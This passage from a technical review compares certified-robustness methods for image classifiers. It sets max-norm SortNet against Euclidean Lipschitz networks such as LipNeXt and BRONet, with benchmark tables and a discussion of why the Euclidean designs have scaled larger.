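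The same paper reports that SABR improves on earlier results by more than a percentage point at 2/255, and MTL-IBP by about two points on TinyImageNet. By the *CTBENCH* figures, SortNet would be roughly 8 points behind in the first case and 11 in the second. The paper also argues that previous evaluations substantially overestimated how well IBP-based training generalizes. SortNet's headline figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of eight runs on the test set.

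Two 2026 papers train a certifiable network to imitate a teacher network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses the same seven-layer architecture for teacher and student. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* lists EXP-IBP, an IBP-based method, among those that advanced certified training on downscaled ImageNet, so SortNet's 9.54% may no longer be the best result there.

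The second of these papers leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when putting its improvements in context, on the grounds that Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that radius. This supports the table's ranking as of February 2026 but leaves open whether a newer max-norm design has passed SortNet's 40.39%. Much of the work on Lipschitz layers has focused on the Euclidean norm. All ten layer constructions that Brau and colleagues tabulate in their 2026 tutorial limit the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

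### Two billion parameters in the Euclidean norm

The largest of these Euclidean networks is LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to two billion parameters, compared with 204 million for the largest SortNet. It uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the Euclidean length of every vector. Each block multiplies the channels at every image position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position, and multiplies by the inverse matrix. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Finally, the network pools each channel by taking its Euclidean norm over all positions. None of these steps can increase the Euclidean length of a perturbation.

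An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices lose their orthogonality. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, because exp(A) is then orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but for small steps the first few terms of its series,

I + A + A²/2,

are accurate enough. Small errors still build up, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

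The table compares LipNeXt's ImageNet results with those of LiResNet and BRONet, two earlier networks certified through Euclidean Lipschitz bounds. Each entry gives accuracy on unperturbed images, followed by certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Extra synthetic images | Euclidean radius 36/255 | Euclidean radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
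| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at a radius of 1. At a radius of 36/255, BRONet uses synthetic images to come within half a percentage point of the largest LipNeXt, with a model less than a twentieth the size. The gains from size are steady but modest. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width did not improve accuracy.

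None of these radii is large in the max norm. Even a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees a max-norm radius of only 0.66/255 for a 224 × 224 image. The ImageNet results can't be compared with SortNet's, which are for 64 × 64 images at 1/255.

The two papers can be compared directly on TinyImageNet, which both use at the same resolution without extra data. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 18.0% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, which converts to 0.97/255 in the max norm after dividing by √d. SortNet certifies 18.18% at 1/255. LipNeXt therefore nearly matches SortNet on a max-norm benchmark despite this conversion, although it was designed only for the Euclidean norm. It also classifies 45.5% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 25.69% for SortNet. The converted figure is a lower bound, so LipNeXt's true robustness in the max norm may be higher.

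On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at a max-norm radius of 1.95/255, converted from a Euclidean radius, but that result depended on synthetic images. Without them, its accuracy is 45.9%, well below SortNet's 56.94% at 2/255. Guaranteeing robustness at a max-norm radius of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius about four times the largest one Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

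### Possible reasons for the difference in scale

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested why Euclidean designs have grown so much larger, but their experiments are relevant to some of the possible reasons.

The max norm has no useful counterpart to orthogonal matrices. Suppose a square matrix preserves the max norm of every vector. Then the absolute values in each row sum to at most 1. Each column is the image of a standard basis vector, which has max norm 1, so the column must contain an entry of 1 or −1. The rest of that entry's row must then be zero. Since this holds for every column, the matrix has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, so it can only reorder its inputs and flip their signs.

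There are only finitely many such matrices of a given size, so training cannot move between them in small steps. LipNeXt's training method relies on orthogonal matrices forming a continuous family. Its shifts and absolute values would work equally well in the max norm, but its matrices and final pooling would need replacements. The mathematics is certain, but it is conjecture that this explains the difference in scale, since SortNet uses distances and doesn't need such matrices.

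Another possible reason is the lack of convolutional designs for the max norm, which Zhang and colleagues name as an open direction. In the Euclidean norm, Hu and colleagues tested how much LipNeXt depends on combining neighbouring positions. Without the shifts that combine them, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. But SortNet's fully connected layers already combine all positions. Unlike convolutions, they do not reuse the same weights across the image.

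There is little evidence on weight sharing in max-norm networks, and it is not encouraging. An earlier convolutional version of the distance network with conventional layers performed slightly worse than the fully connected one. The larger SortNet in the results table is partly convolutional, but its first layer uses windows of 60 × 60 pixels on 64 × 64 images, so it applies the same weights at only four positions. It needed about four times the computation of the smaller SortNet and raised the median certified accuracy by 0.2 points on TinyImageNet and 0.5 on ImageNet. Designs with small local windows could behave differently.

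The experimental evidence is better that sparse gradients hinder training. Distance networks trained poorly until Zhang and colleagues began training them with ℓp distances. SortNet needs the same remedy because each random maximum passes its gradient to a single input, whereas an orthogonal layer passes gradients to all its inputs and preserves their length. The experiments show that sparse gradients hurt networks of five or six layers, but whether they also prevent much larger or deeper networks from improving is untested.

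Some of the difference may reflect computing budgets and hardware. LipNeXt consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which current chips perform quickly at low precision. Hu and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter version on eight H100 processors. SortNet needs custom code to compute its maximums, and its largest ImageNet run took four days on two graphics cards in 2022. Zhang and colleagues suspected that larger models would do better.

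Increasing model size alone may not improve certified accuracy on small datasets. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 without extra data, its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the drop to overfitting.
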